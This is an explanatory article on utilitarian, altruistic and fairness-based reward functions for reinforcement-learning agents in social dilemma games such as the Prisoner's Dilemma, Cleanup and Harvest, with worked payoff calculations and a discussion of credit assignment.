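# Utilitarian, altruistic and fairness-based reward functions for reinforcement-learning agents in social dilemmas

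## Social dilemmas, learning agents and moral rewards

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, or fears a loss from cooperating, yet everyone does better if all cooperate. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) defines the term broadly as a conflict between immediate self-interest and longer-term collective interests. Standard examples are a fishery that its users empty too fast and an irrigation canal that nobody wants to maintain.

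Researchers in artificial intelligence use small games with this structure to study how computer programs treat one another. The programs, called agents, learn by reinforcement. An agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. If the reward is just what the agent wins in the game, the agent learns to act in its own interest. A designer who wants it to promote total welfare, the other players' welfare or equality has to write that goal into the reward as a formula. This is the usual way to build ethics into such agents. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), lists 22 papers that change the reward function and eight that change the agent's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions.

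### Greed, fear and three games

The simplest dilemmas have two players who choose at the same moment, without talking, between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). If the game treats both players alike, four numbers describe it. Each player gets R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

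1. R > P: mutual cooperation pays each player more than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: two cooperators earn more between them than a defector and a cooperator do.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition covers the two motives for defecting. Greed (T > R) is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and fear (P > S) is the loss from cooperating with a defector. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures them as T − R and P − S. Three classic games cover the possible combinations of greed and fear. The versions below come from *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

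| | Prisoner's Dilemma: other plays C | other plays D | Volunteer's Dilemma: other plays C | other plays D | Stag Hunt: other plays C | other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma (T=4, R=3, P=2, S=1), greed and fear are both 1, so a player earns exactly one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Each player then gets 2, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 3.

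The Volunteer's Dilemma, or Chicken (T=5, R=4, S=2, P=1), has greed without fear. Someone has to do an unpleasant job, and if nobody does it, both players get the lowest payoff. A player does better by defecting against a cooperator but by cooperating with a defector, so in each of the two pure equilibria one player volunteers and the other takes advantage. The Stag Hunt (R=5, T=4, P=2, S=1) has fear without greed. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. A hunter gains nothing by abandoning a partner who will cooperate, but one who doubts the partner is safer hunting hare, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. With these payoffs, a player who thinks the other will cooperate with a probability above 1/2 should cooperate in the Stag Hunt and defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Below 1/2, the player should do the opposite in each game.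 In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives the higher expected payoff whatever the player believes about the other.

*Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends the definition to players with unequal payoffs by requiring the inequalities to hold for each player separately.

### How a selfish agent learns to defect

Learning agents usually play these games many times over. In the experiments of Tennant and colleagues, two agents play the same game for 10,000 rounds. Each agent sees what both players did in the previous round, which is its state s, and keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for every state and action. With four possible states and two actions, the table has eight entries. An entry estimates how much reward the agent will collect from now on if it takes action a in state s and acts for the best afterwards, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. After each round the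 agent corrects one entry by a rule known as Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the larger of the two table entries for that state. The discount factor γ, 0.9 in these experiments, sets how much future rewards count. The learning rate η (many papers write α) sets how far each round moves the estimate, and Tennant and colleagues use 0.01. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate from the latest round and the previous table entry.

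All entries start at 0. Suppose both agents cooperated in the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one now defects while its partner cooperates again. The reward is 4 and the entries for the new state are still 0, so the entry for defecting rises from 0 to 0.01 × (4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.04. If the agent had cooperated instead, the entry for cooperating would have risen to 0.03. If the partner had defected, the agent's entry would have risen to 0.02 for defecting or 0.01 for cooperating.

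Early in training the agents explore by choosing mostly at random, and the share of random choices falls steadily to zero. Against a random partner, defection earns 3 on average and cooperation 2, and the agent's current choice doesn't affect what the partner does next. The estimates therefore head towards 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 for defecting and 29 for cooperating, in every state. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) note in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that under fully random play, always-defect is the only policy at which the estimates can settle. As the randomness fades, each agent defects more, and its partner comes to earn 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating. *Learned Collusion* (2023) similarly describes how an agent that faces a frequent defector occasionally tries cooperation and each time finds that defecting was better.

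In experiments by Tennant and colleagues, two selfish agents ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They did so less often in games that lack one of the Prisoner's Dilemma's motives for defecting. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the pair ended in mutual defection in at most a quarter of runs and cooperated in 21%. In the Stag Hunt, they ended in mutual defection in 36% of runs.

Repetition makes cooperation between selfish players possible in principle. A partner playing grim trigger, for example, cooperates only after a round in which both cooperated. At γ = 0.9, cooperating with it for ever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while defecting once, followed by mutual defection from then on, is worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. But learners who start from random play have little chance of finding such an arrangement. Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners playing against copies of themselves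 can instead learn Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates after any round in which the two players made the same move. This requires starting estimates optimistic enough that defection earns less than the learners expected, so both copies switch to cooperation. Pavlov is stable only if γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), however. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 that ratio is exactly 1, so Pavlov is not stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma above for any discount factor below 1. In *Learned Collusion*, more experimentation let agents escape from defection fairly often, but their joint cooperation soon broke down.

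### From game payoff to moral reward

Social psychologists had terms for changing what a player wants long before anyone applied the idea to learning agents. Interdependence theory, which John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed from 1959 onwards, distinguishes the situation people are objectively in from the one they act on. Gaines (2016), in *Personality and Close Relationship Processes*, describes the "given situation" as the costs and benefits that exist without any regard for the partner, and the "effective situation" as those that direct behaviour once the person has taken broader concerns into account. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, applied the matrix form of this idea to learning agents. The rules of the game define a given matrix, and the player transforms each outcome according to its preferences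 to produce an effective matrix.

One of their illustrations is a player who cares only about the other's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the other player 3 or 4, depending on what that player does, and defecting gives 1 or 2, so cooperation is two points better in the effective matrix either way. A competitive player, who wants the largest lead, scores 0 or −3 by cooperating and 3 or 0 by defecting, and so has a stronger reason to defect than a selfish player.

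For a learning agent, the transformation changes the reward term r in the update rule. The game payoff, which papers call extrinsic reward, is the reward set by the game itself. The moral reward is what the agent learns from once a designer has added a moral preference. Replacing every payoff in the matrix with the corresponding moral reward gives the effective game, and the learning algorithm runs on it unchanged. A designer can therefore partly predict a formula's effect on paper by recalculating T, R, P and S and checking greed and fear again. For the player who cares only about the other, the new values are T=1, R=3, P=2 and S=4, so greed and fear are both −2 and the dilemma is gone.

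Designers give agents moral rewards in two ways. Tennant and colleagues replace the agent's payoff entirely, so its own winnings count only if the moral formula includes them. Most other work keeps the agent's own payoff and adds a term to it. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues subtract penalties for inequality. McKee and colleagues subtract a penalty for straying from a preferred division of reward. The word "intrinsic" causes some confusion because Tennant and colleagues use it for the whole substitute reward and Hughes and colleagues use it only for the added term.

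Replacing an agent's own payoff with a moral reward can produce different preferences from adding a moral term to it. An agent rewarded only for equality has no reason to prefer payoffs of 3 each to 2 each, whereas an agent rewarded for both equality and its own payoff does. However, an added term needs a weight, and the right weight depends on the game. McKee and colleagues searched for the weight that gave the highest group returns and settled on 0.2 in one game and 0.1 in another. The distinction between the two methods is not always sharp, since the sum of both players' payoffs can be read either as a replacement for the agent's own payoff or as that payoff plus a term for the other player's.

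Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. In these games the results are payoffs, so a consequentialist reward is a function of the players' payoffs. A utilitarian reward is their sum. An altruistic reward gives weight to others' payoffs, either alongside the agent's own or in place of it, and an egalitarian reward falls as the gap between payoffs widens. Norm-based rewards instead depend on the act itself. In experiments by Tennant and colleagues, one agent loses 5 points whenever it defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and another gains 5 whenever it cooperates.

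A norm-based agent of this kind needs to see only what the players did, while a consequentialist agent has to know what the others received, which is often private outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) drops the assumption that agents can see one another's rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees the others do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

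### Cleanup and Harvest

A single choice between C and D models a task like maintaining a canal poorly. Leibo and colleagues pointed out that real cooperation extends over time, comes in degrees and is a property of whole policies, and that people often have only partial information about what others are doing. They therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, a game with many states and time steps. To test whether a game qualifies, researchers sort policies into cooperative and defecting sets, let them play each other, and check whether the long-run returns satisfy the four social dilemma inequalities.

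A matrix becomes unwieldy for larger groups, so Hughes and colleagues plot the average returns of cooperators and defectors against the number of players who cooperate. Fear means that defectors do better when there are few cooperators, and greed means that they do better when there are many. They drew these curves for two games of their own by training agents in modified versions where some players could not clean (in Cleanup) or could not pick apples in sparse areas (in Harvest). The curves showed that both games met the criteria for a social dilemma.

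The two games run on a grid seen from above, with five players who each see a 15-by-15 window. A player earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. In Cleanup, the apples grow in a field fed by a separate river. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each time step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing above a threshold. Each episode starts just beyond that threshold, so no apples grow until a player cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward and takes the player away from the field. This makes Cleanup a public-goods problem, in which one player gives up reward to provide something for all.

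Players in Harvest need restraint because an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per time step is 0.05 with three or more apples within a distance of two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. A player who takes the last apple in an area gets 1 point but ends regrowth there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode, and leaving that apple helps only if everyone else leaves it too.

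In both games every player also carries a fining beam. A hit deducts 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, while a miss deducts nothing. Players can use the beam to punish free-riders, but each hit reduces the group's total by 51 points, the value of 51 apples. McKee and colleagues found that selfish populations began training with negative returns for this reason. The agents soon learned to stop shooting, but not to cooperate. In Cleanup their mean collective return at the end of training was −9.9, meaning they produced practically nothing.

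Both games are still widely used, but their rules vary from paper to paper. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps the fines of 1 and 50 but, in one experiment, makes the cleaning beam fail half the time. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), agents lose a point for cleaning, and the penalty beam also removes its target for 25 steps. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses ten players in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues use a variant called HarvestPatch, in which the apples are in separate patches. Raw scores from different papers are therefore seldom comparable.

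Language models also struggle with these dilemmas, as simpler agents did before them. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in teams of five copies on extended versions with hidden rules. Every team exhausted its orchard before the end of the trial, although Claude's lasted much longer than the rest. In the cleaning game, nearly every team left the work to fewer and fewer members as the trials went on. One agent wrote in its notes: "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." The models saw only their own scores and had no moral reward, and the test covered just three configurations of each game, but the results suggest that general ability alone is not enough to sustain cooperation.

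### Measuring what the group achieves

Researchers judge outcomes by game payoffs rather than moral rewards, since an agent can earn a high moral reward while the group's payoffs are low. The most common measure is collective return, the sum of all agents' game payoffs over an episode. Equality is 1 minus some version of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone receives the same. Minimum return is what the worst-off agent gets. The values of these three measures for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with equality as Tennant and colleagues compute it, are as follows.

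| Payoffs | Collective return | Equality | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (3, 3) | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| One defects (4, 1) | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Both defect (2, 2) | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The equality column has the same value for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the collective return of 5 does not show that one player got four fifths of it.

The definitions of equality also differ. For two payoffs x and y, Tennant and colleagues use 1 − |x − y| / (x + y), which falls to 0 when one player has everything. The formula of Hughes and colleagues, for N agents with episode returns R₁ to R_N, is

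E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

With two players, this equals 1 − |x − y| / (2(x + y)), so payoffs of 4 and 1 score 0.7 instead of 0.4, and the score cannot drop below 0.5 unless a return is negative. Tennant and colleagues score each round and add up the results, while Hughes and colleagues compare totals for the whole episode. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would therefore look unequal on the first method and perfectly equal on the second. Guo and colleagues warn that the Gini coefficient becomes less reliable when a group eats few apples.

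Some of these measures match the rewards being tested. As Tennant and colleagues observe, collective return is the utilitarian reward added up over time, and their equality measure is the reward of their egalitarian agent. A comparison on one measure alone can therefore favour the agent that trained on it. No agent in their experiments had minimum return as its goal, so it is a useful independent check. It also reveals a failure that totals hide in Cleanup, where some agent has to leave the apples to clean. Mohamed and colleagues found that their most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing. They now report the lowest return beside the collective one, and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* uses the worst-off agent's return as an objective.

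## Rewarding an agent with the total payoff

The simplest moral reward adds up everyone's payoffs. In the two-player games of Tennant and colleagues, a utilitarian agent that earns x while its partner earns y learns from the reward x + y. With N players the reward becomes

u = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N

and has the same value for every agent that uses it. Papers on cooperative learning call it a shared, common, team or global reward. If all the agents train on it, they no longer have conflicting interests, because any outcome that is better for one agent's reward is better for every other's.

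### When the sum favours cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, a utilitarian player's effective game consists of the totals:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 6 | 5 |
| **D** | 5 | 4 |

Cooperating adds one point to the total whatever the other player does, so it is the dominant choice. Greed and fear were each 1 in the original game and are now each −1.

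A utilitarian player should cooperate with a cooperator if 2R > T + S, and with a defector if T + S > 2P. The first inequality always holds because it is part of the definition of a social dilemma, but the second can fail. The table below shows whether each inequality holds in the three classic games and in a harsher Prisoner's Dilemma where the lone cooperator's payoff S is −1 instead of 1.

| Game | 2R | T + S | 2P | Cooperate with a cooperator? | Cooperate with a defector? |
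|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 5 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 8 | 7 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 5 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with S = −1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | Yes | No |

In the harsher game, rewarding the total payoff removes greed but leaves some fear. Two utilitarian players face a kind of Stag Hunt, in which each should cooperate only if it thinks the other will cooperate with probability above 1/4. Learners that begin with random play should still reach mutual cooperation, because against a partner who cooperates half the time, cooperating raises the expected total by R − P compared with defecting, and R − P is positive in every social dilemma.

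The second inequality also determines whether others can exploit the agent. It is equivalent to T − P > P − S, meaning the partner gains more from the agent's cooperation than the agent loses by it. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a defector loses one point and gives its partner two. Against a partner who always defects, a utilitarian agent therefore cooperates in every round, earning 1 each time while the partner earns 4. With S = −1 the same agent would defect, because it would lose three points to give its partner two. Its protection depends on the payoffs, not on how the partner has behaved. Retaliation makes sense under this reward only if it changes the partner's later behaviour enough to make up for the total points lost. Tennant and colleagues measured how far selfish learners exploit utilitarian agents.

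### A good objective can be a poor training signal

These calculations assume that the agent already knows how its choice affects the total. A learning agent has to work this out from the rewards it receives, and in a large group most of the variation in the total comes from other agents.

Suppose 100 agents play the original Prisoner's Dilemma in 50 separate pairs, and each learns from the total payoff of all 100. Every cooperator adds one point, so the total is 200 plus the number of cooperators. If the other 99 agents choose at random, their choices vary the total with a standard deviation of about 5, while the agent's own choice changes it by 1. If the agent compares one round in which it cooperated with one in which it defected, the defecting round will have the higher total about 42% of the time. With only two agents, the defecting round never has the higher total. With N agents, an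 agent that cooperates in half its rounds and defects in the other half needs about 4(N − 1) rounds to separate the average totals for the two actions by two standard errors. That is roughly 400 rounds for 100 agents and 40,000 for 10,000.

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The linear growth in the example reflects a general limit. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved that in the worst case, algorithms that learn only from a global reward need a number of examples that grows roughly linearly with the number of agents, while for algorithms that use local rewards the number can grow only logarithmically. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured the noise in a one-step congestion game. The variance of each agent's estimated gradient, the direction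 in which it should adjust its policy, rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

Agents can take a long time to learn from the total payoff. In an early experiment, reported in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999), 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors produced a reward of x·exp(−x/6), which peaks at six visitors and then falls towards zero. When each agent learned from an equal share of its own night's reward, the agents overcrowded all seven nights, and the total reward was poor and got worse with time. Agents that learned from the total reached the best possible result, but they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with a better-designed reward signal.

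A shared reward can also produce "lazy agents", which contribute little while others do the work. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, illustrate the problem with a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. Once one player is the better shot, the team scores less on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. They observed the same pattern in simple maze tasks where a single learner controlled two agents, one of which became useful while the other stayed idle. Unlike a selfish free-rider, which gets a higher payoff by staying idle, a lazy agent would earn more reward by helping well but has not discovered how.

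Hughes and colleagues say this problem makes simply optimising group reward ineffective in dilemmas like Cleanup. But in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), agents rewarded with the total payoff did better than agents rewarded individually in all nine multi-step dilemmas tested. The mean return rose from 67 to 420 in an open version of Harvest and from 0 to 970 in Clean Up (a version of Cleanup). Agents in Clean Up that valued another agent's point at half a point of their own did better still, reaching 1,780, nearly twice the return of agents that valued all points equally. Guo and colleagues think that keeping some individual incentive made credit assignment easier. The best weight varied between games. In Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value when one agent gives them to another, giving other agents' points half weight instead of equal weight cut the return from 505 to 299.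 So a designer who wants a high total can sometimes get a higher one by rewarding agents with something other than the total.

### Difference rewards and value decomposition

One remedy keeps the total as the goal but subtracts the part of it that the agent did not cause. The difference reward is

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

where G is the total and G₋ᵢ is what the total would have been without agent i's action, or with a fixed default action in its place. In the example with 100 agents, let the default be defection. An agent that cooperates then receives exactly 1 and an agent that defects receives 0, whatever the other 99 do. The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own choice, so any change in its action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. Wolpert and colleagues called their version the "wonderful life" utility, after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he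 had never existed. It was the signal that solved the bar problem more than 30 times faster.

Difference rewards are hard to obtain because they require knowledge of something that did not happen. The designer needs either a formula for the total or a simulator that can run the same moment again. Value decomposition avoids this requirement by learning how to split the total. Sunehag and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the team's expected future reward as a sum of one term per agent:

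Q(all histories, all actions) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far, and aᵢ is its action. Training compares only the sum with the team's reward. After training, each agent picks the action that maximises its own term, which also maximises the sum. In the paper's two-player maze tasks, agents trained this way did much better than either a single central learner or independent learners trained on the team reward.

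The approximation is exact for the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where each cooperator adds one point, but not for the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the first volunteer raises the total from 2 to 7 and the second only from 7 to 8. The error does no harm there, since both players should volunteer anyway. It matters when one volunteer is enough and a second is a waste, because two identical agents with identical estimates will both act or both hold back. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses such a game, in which two agents each decide whether to repair a component of a system with built-in redundancy. It finds limits in the additive method and in QMIX, a more flexible version that requires only that the team's value never falls when one agent's term rises. In SocialJax, additive decomposition beat individual reward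 in several games but did poorly in the harder ones.

### Do the remedies suffice?

Recent experiments support difference rewards when a simulator can compute them exactly, but give less support to learned substitutes. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulated wildfire that can be restored to any moment and replayed with the same random events. Eight firefighting agents trained on either the team's reward or a difference reward, which measured how much burning each agent's action had prevented in that step. The average burning time across the map, where lower is better, was 26.6% with the team's reward and 20.9% with difference rewards, and it was lower with difference rewards in all eight pairs of training runs. A simple local reward for fighting nearby fires gave 24.7%.

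The learned alternative scored 27.0%, no better than the shared reward. It followed the design of COMA, which trains a "critic" to predict the team's return for each action an agent might take and credits the chosen action with its advantage over the agent's average action. The critics that Moghaddasi examined predicted team returns well, with R² above 0.9, but their credit estimates for individual actions were 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A critic can predict the team's return accurately without identifying what any one agent contributed, because most of the return does not depend on that agent.

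*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that every valid contribution signal has the same expected gradient as the shared reward, so it can help only by reducing variance. A designer who wants a utilitarian agent can therefore use such a signal to speed up learning without changing the moral goal, whereas an invalid signal may change it. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe a region of a scan and another agent combines their texts. Removing one text and generating the report again measures both what the missing text was worth and how well the last agent copes with a gap it does not normally face.

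According to Yang and Liu, remedies such as difference rewards, value decomposition and COMA still leave noise that grows with the number of agents. The example with 100 agents avoids this only because each agent's contribution is independent of the others. If the value of one agent's action depends on what others do, the randomness in their actions remains in the difference reward. Yang and Liu instead added guidance from an engineering model of how an efficient system should look, and trained up to 1,500 agents on cloud scheduling and power supply. Their method needs a model that correctly indicates how to improve the system, and few social dilemmas have one.

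The standard methods can also fail in small groups. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) gave two agents one key and two locked doors. Each agent earned a small reward for opening its own door, and both earned a larger one if both doors opened, so the first agent had to drop the key for the second. Neither could see when the other had dropped it. Additive decomposition, QMIX, COMA and MAPPO (a widely used method with a central critic) all reached the joint reward less often than agents acting at random. When agents could see their own last action, simpler policy-gradient agents did much better than random, but the specialised methods still failed. Lazy agents also persist in teams of language models, according to *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025).

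Social dilemmas have one advantage over ordinary team tasks, which is that each agent's payoff is available before the payoffs are summed. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, argue that it is wasteful to merge known rewards into one number and then try to recover the parts. Their method keeps the rewards separate and counts another agent's reward only from the first moment the learner's action could have affected it. In the example with 50 pairs, each agent would ignore the 98 players outside its own pair and learn from a total of 6, 5 or 4, as in the two-player game. The method helps most when agents seldom affect one another. If every agent immediately affects every other, it reduces to learning from the ordinary total. Cleanup is probably closer to the second case, because one agent's cleaning changes the supply of apples for the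 whole group.

### Total or average

Some designers reward agents with the average payoff instead of the total. In a group of fixed size, this doesn't change how outcomes rank, because every total is divided by the same N. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, totals of 6, 5 and 4 become averages of 3, 2.5 and 2. Le and Ta treat the sum and the average as one objective, and SocialJax describes the common reward as the total in one place and as an equal share of the total in another.

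Using the average instead of the total shrinks the learning signal. With 100 agents, one more cooperator raises the total by 1 but the average by 0.01. Averaging shrinks the noise by the same factor, so it does not make credit assignment harder, but it can still affect training. A Q-learner whose estimates start at zero makes the same choices either way if it takes the action with the highest estimate except for a fixed share of random choices. If its chance of choosing an action depends on the gap between estimates, as in the bar experiment, smaller rewards make its choices more random. PPO, the algorithm behind many of these experiments, rescales its learning signal within each batch, so a constant factor cancels out, as Moghaddasi points out. The factor does matter when a designer adds the group term to the agent's own payoff, because it sets how much the group counts.

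Maximizing the total payoff and maximizing the average payoff become different moral goals if the size of the group can change. If two players earn 3 each, adding a third who earns 1 raises the total from 6 to 7 but lowers the average from 3 to about 2.3.

### What the sum leaves out

The total payoff does not depend on how it is divided. Payoffs of 4 and 1 give the same total as 2.5 each, or as 5 and 0. In a social dilemma, the condition 2R > T + S ensures that mutual cooperation produces a higher total than one-sided exploitation, but a small change to the payoffs can break this condition. If T rises from 4 to 6, one-sided defection produces a total of 7, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. Two utilitarian agents would then do best if one always exploited the other, and neither would gain by taking turns.

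Tennant and colleagues mention the philosophical version of this objection, that consequentialism may permit exploiting a few people for the good of the majority. Maximizing the total can also sacrifice the majority for the good of a few, as the bar problem shows. With 168 agents and seven nights, the highest total comes from sending six agents to the bar on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. If the visitors share each night's reward equally, 36 agents get about 0.37 each and 132 get practically nothing. Sending 24 agents each night would give everyone about 0.02, but the total would be less than a quarter as large.

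The standard utilitarian reply, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, is that the quantity to add up is welfare, and an extra unit of money or food usually does more good for someone who has little. Suppose a player's welfare is the square root of its payoff. Payoffs of 4 and 1 then give a total welfare of 3, whereas payoffs of 2.5 each give about 3.16, so a utilitarian prefers the equal split without valuing equality for its own sake. Inequality may also lower welfare indirectly, for example if players who receive less stop cooperating, and a sum taken over a long enough period would include that loss.

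The reply justifies some concern for equality, but not necessarily as much as critics want. With square-root welfare in the bar problem, the best arrangement has 12 agents on each of six nights and 96 on the seventh. That doubles the number who benefit but still leaves more than half with almost nothing. The reply also fails if the payoffs already measure welfare, because they then include any diminishing returns. The sum reward in these experiments adds up raw game points, so it reflects diminishing returns only if the designer has built them into the payoffs. Whether game points can measure welfare at all is a separate question. Experiments that compare the sum with fairer objectives measure how much total payoff a group must give up for a more equal division.

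## Altruism as a weight on other agents' payoffs

Adding up payoffs counts another player's point exactly as much as the agent's own. A more general reward lets the designer choose how much it counts. If an agent earns x and its partner earns y, the altruistic reward is

(1 − a)·x + a·y

where a is the altruism weight. At a = 0 the agent is selfish, and at a = 1 it is selfless and cares only about its partner. At a = 1/2 it receives half the total, so it ranks outcomes exactly as a utilitarian agent does. The weight also sets an exchange rate. The agent will give up one point of its own if its partner gains more than (1 − a)/a points, which is two points at a = 1/3, one point at a = 1/2 and a third of a point at a = 3/4.

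### The weight that makes cooperation dominant

The altruism weight changes only two of the four payoffs. When both players cooperate or both defect, they receive the same amount, and any weighted average of R and R is still R. An agent that defects on a cooperator now receives (1 − a)T + aS, and one that cooperates with a defector receives (1 − a)S + aT. In the effective game, therefore,

greed = (T − R) − a(T − S)

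fear = (P − S) − a(T − S)

Greed disappears when a reaches (T − R)/(T − S), and fear disappears when a reaches (P − S)/(T − S). Above both values, cooperation is the dominant choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, each threshold is 1/3:

| Weight a | Defect on a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperate with a defector | Greed and fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
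| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

At a weight of exactly 1/3 the agent is indifferent, so a designer would pick a slightly higher one. The Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt from the first section also need a weight of 1/3, although greed is the only motive to remove in the Volunteer's Dilemma and fear is the only one in the Stag Hunt.

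In other games the two thresholds differ. In the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma with S = −1, greed disappears at a weight of 1/5 and fear at 3/5. Between those weights the players face a Stag Hunt. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, fear disappears first, at 1/5, and greed at 2/5. Between those weights the players face a Volunteer's Dilemma.

The greed threshold is always below 1/2, because 2R > T + S in every social dilemma. The fear threshold is below 1/2 only if T + S > 2P. The harsher game doesn't meet this condition, so a utilitarian agent still has some fear there. A designer could remove that fear by raising the weight above 3/5, but the agent would then cooperate with defectors even though this lowers the total payoff.

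*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) derives the same two thresholds for an altruistic trait in an evolving population. In its model, cooperation evolves only in the phase where conditional cooperators replace conditional defectors. Conditional cooperators reward altruists and punish selfishness, while conditional defectors do the opposite. A conditional cooperator behaves like an agent whose weight on others' payoffs is high enough to remove greed but too low to remove fear.

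### The same concern under different conventions

Papers on altruism use several formulas, so the same altruism weight can mean different things. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, weight the agent's own payoff against all agents' total payoff, which includes the agent's own payoff again. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple of the total to the agent's full payoff. They also prove how to convert between these two formulas and two others.

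The conversion can be done by hand, because only the value of another player's point relative to the agent's own matters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating loses the agent one point and gives the partner two, so it is at least as good as defecting when the partner's point is worth at least half of the agent's own. Chen and colleagues' formula simplifies to own + α·other, so the threshold is α = 1/2. Apt and Schäfer's formula is (1 + α)·own + α·other, so the relative value is α/(1 + α), which equals 1/2 when α = 1.

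| Reward | Value at the Prisoner's Dilemma threshold | Value that counts both players equally |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − a)·own + a·other | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (1 − β)·own + β·average of both | 2/3 | 1 |
| (1 − α)·own + α·total (Chen and colleagues) | 1/2 | 1 |
| own + α·total (Apt and Schäfer) | 1 | no finite value |

An "altruism level of 0.5" may therefore describe a utilitarian agent or one that values others' payoffs half as much as its own. Only the formula in the first row can describe an agent that puts others ahead of itself. Chen and colleagues deliberately exclude such agents because they take altruism to mean caring about others' costs at most as much as one's own.

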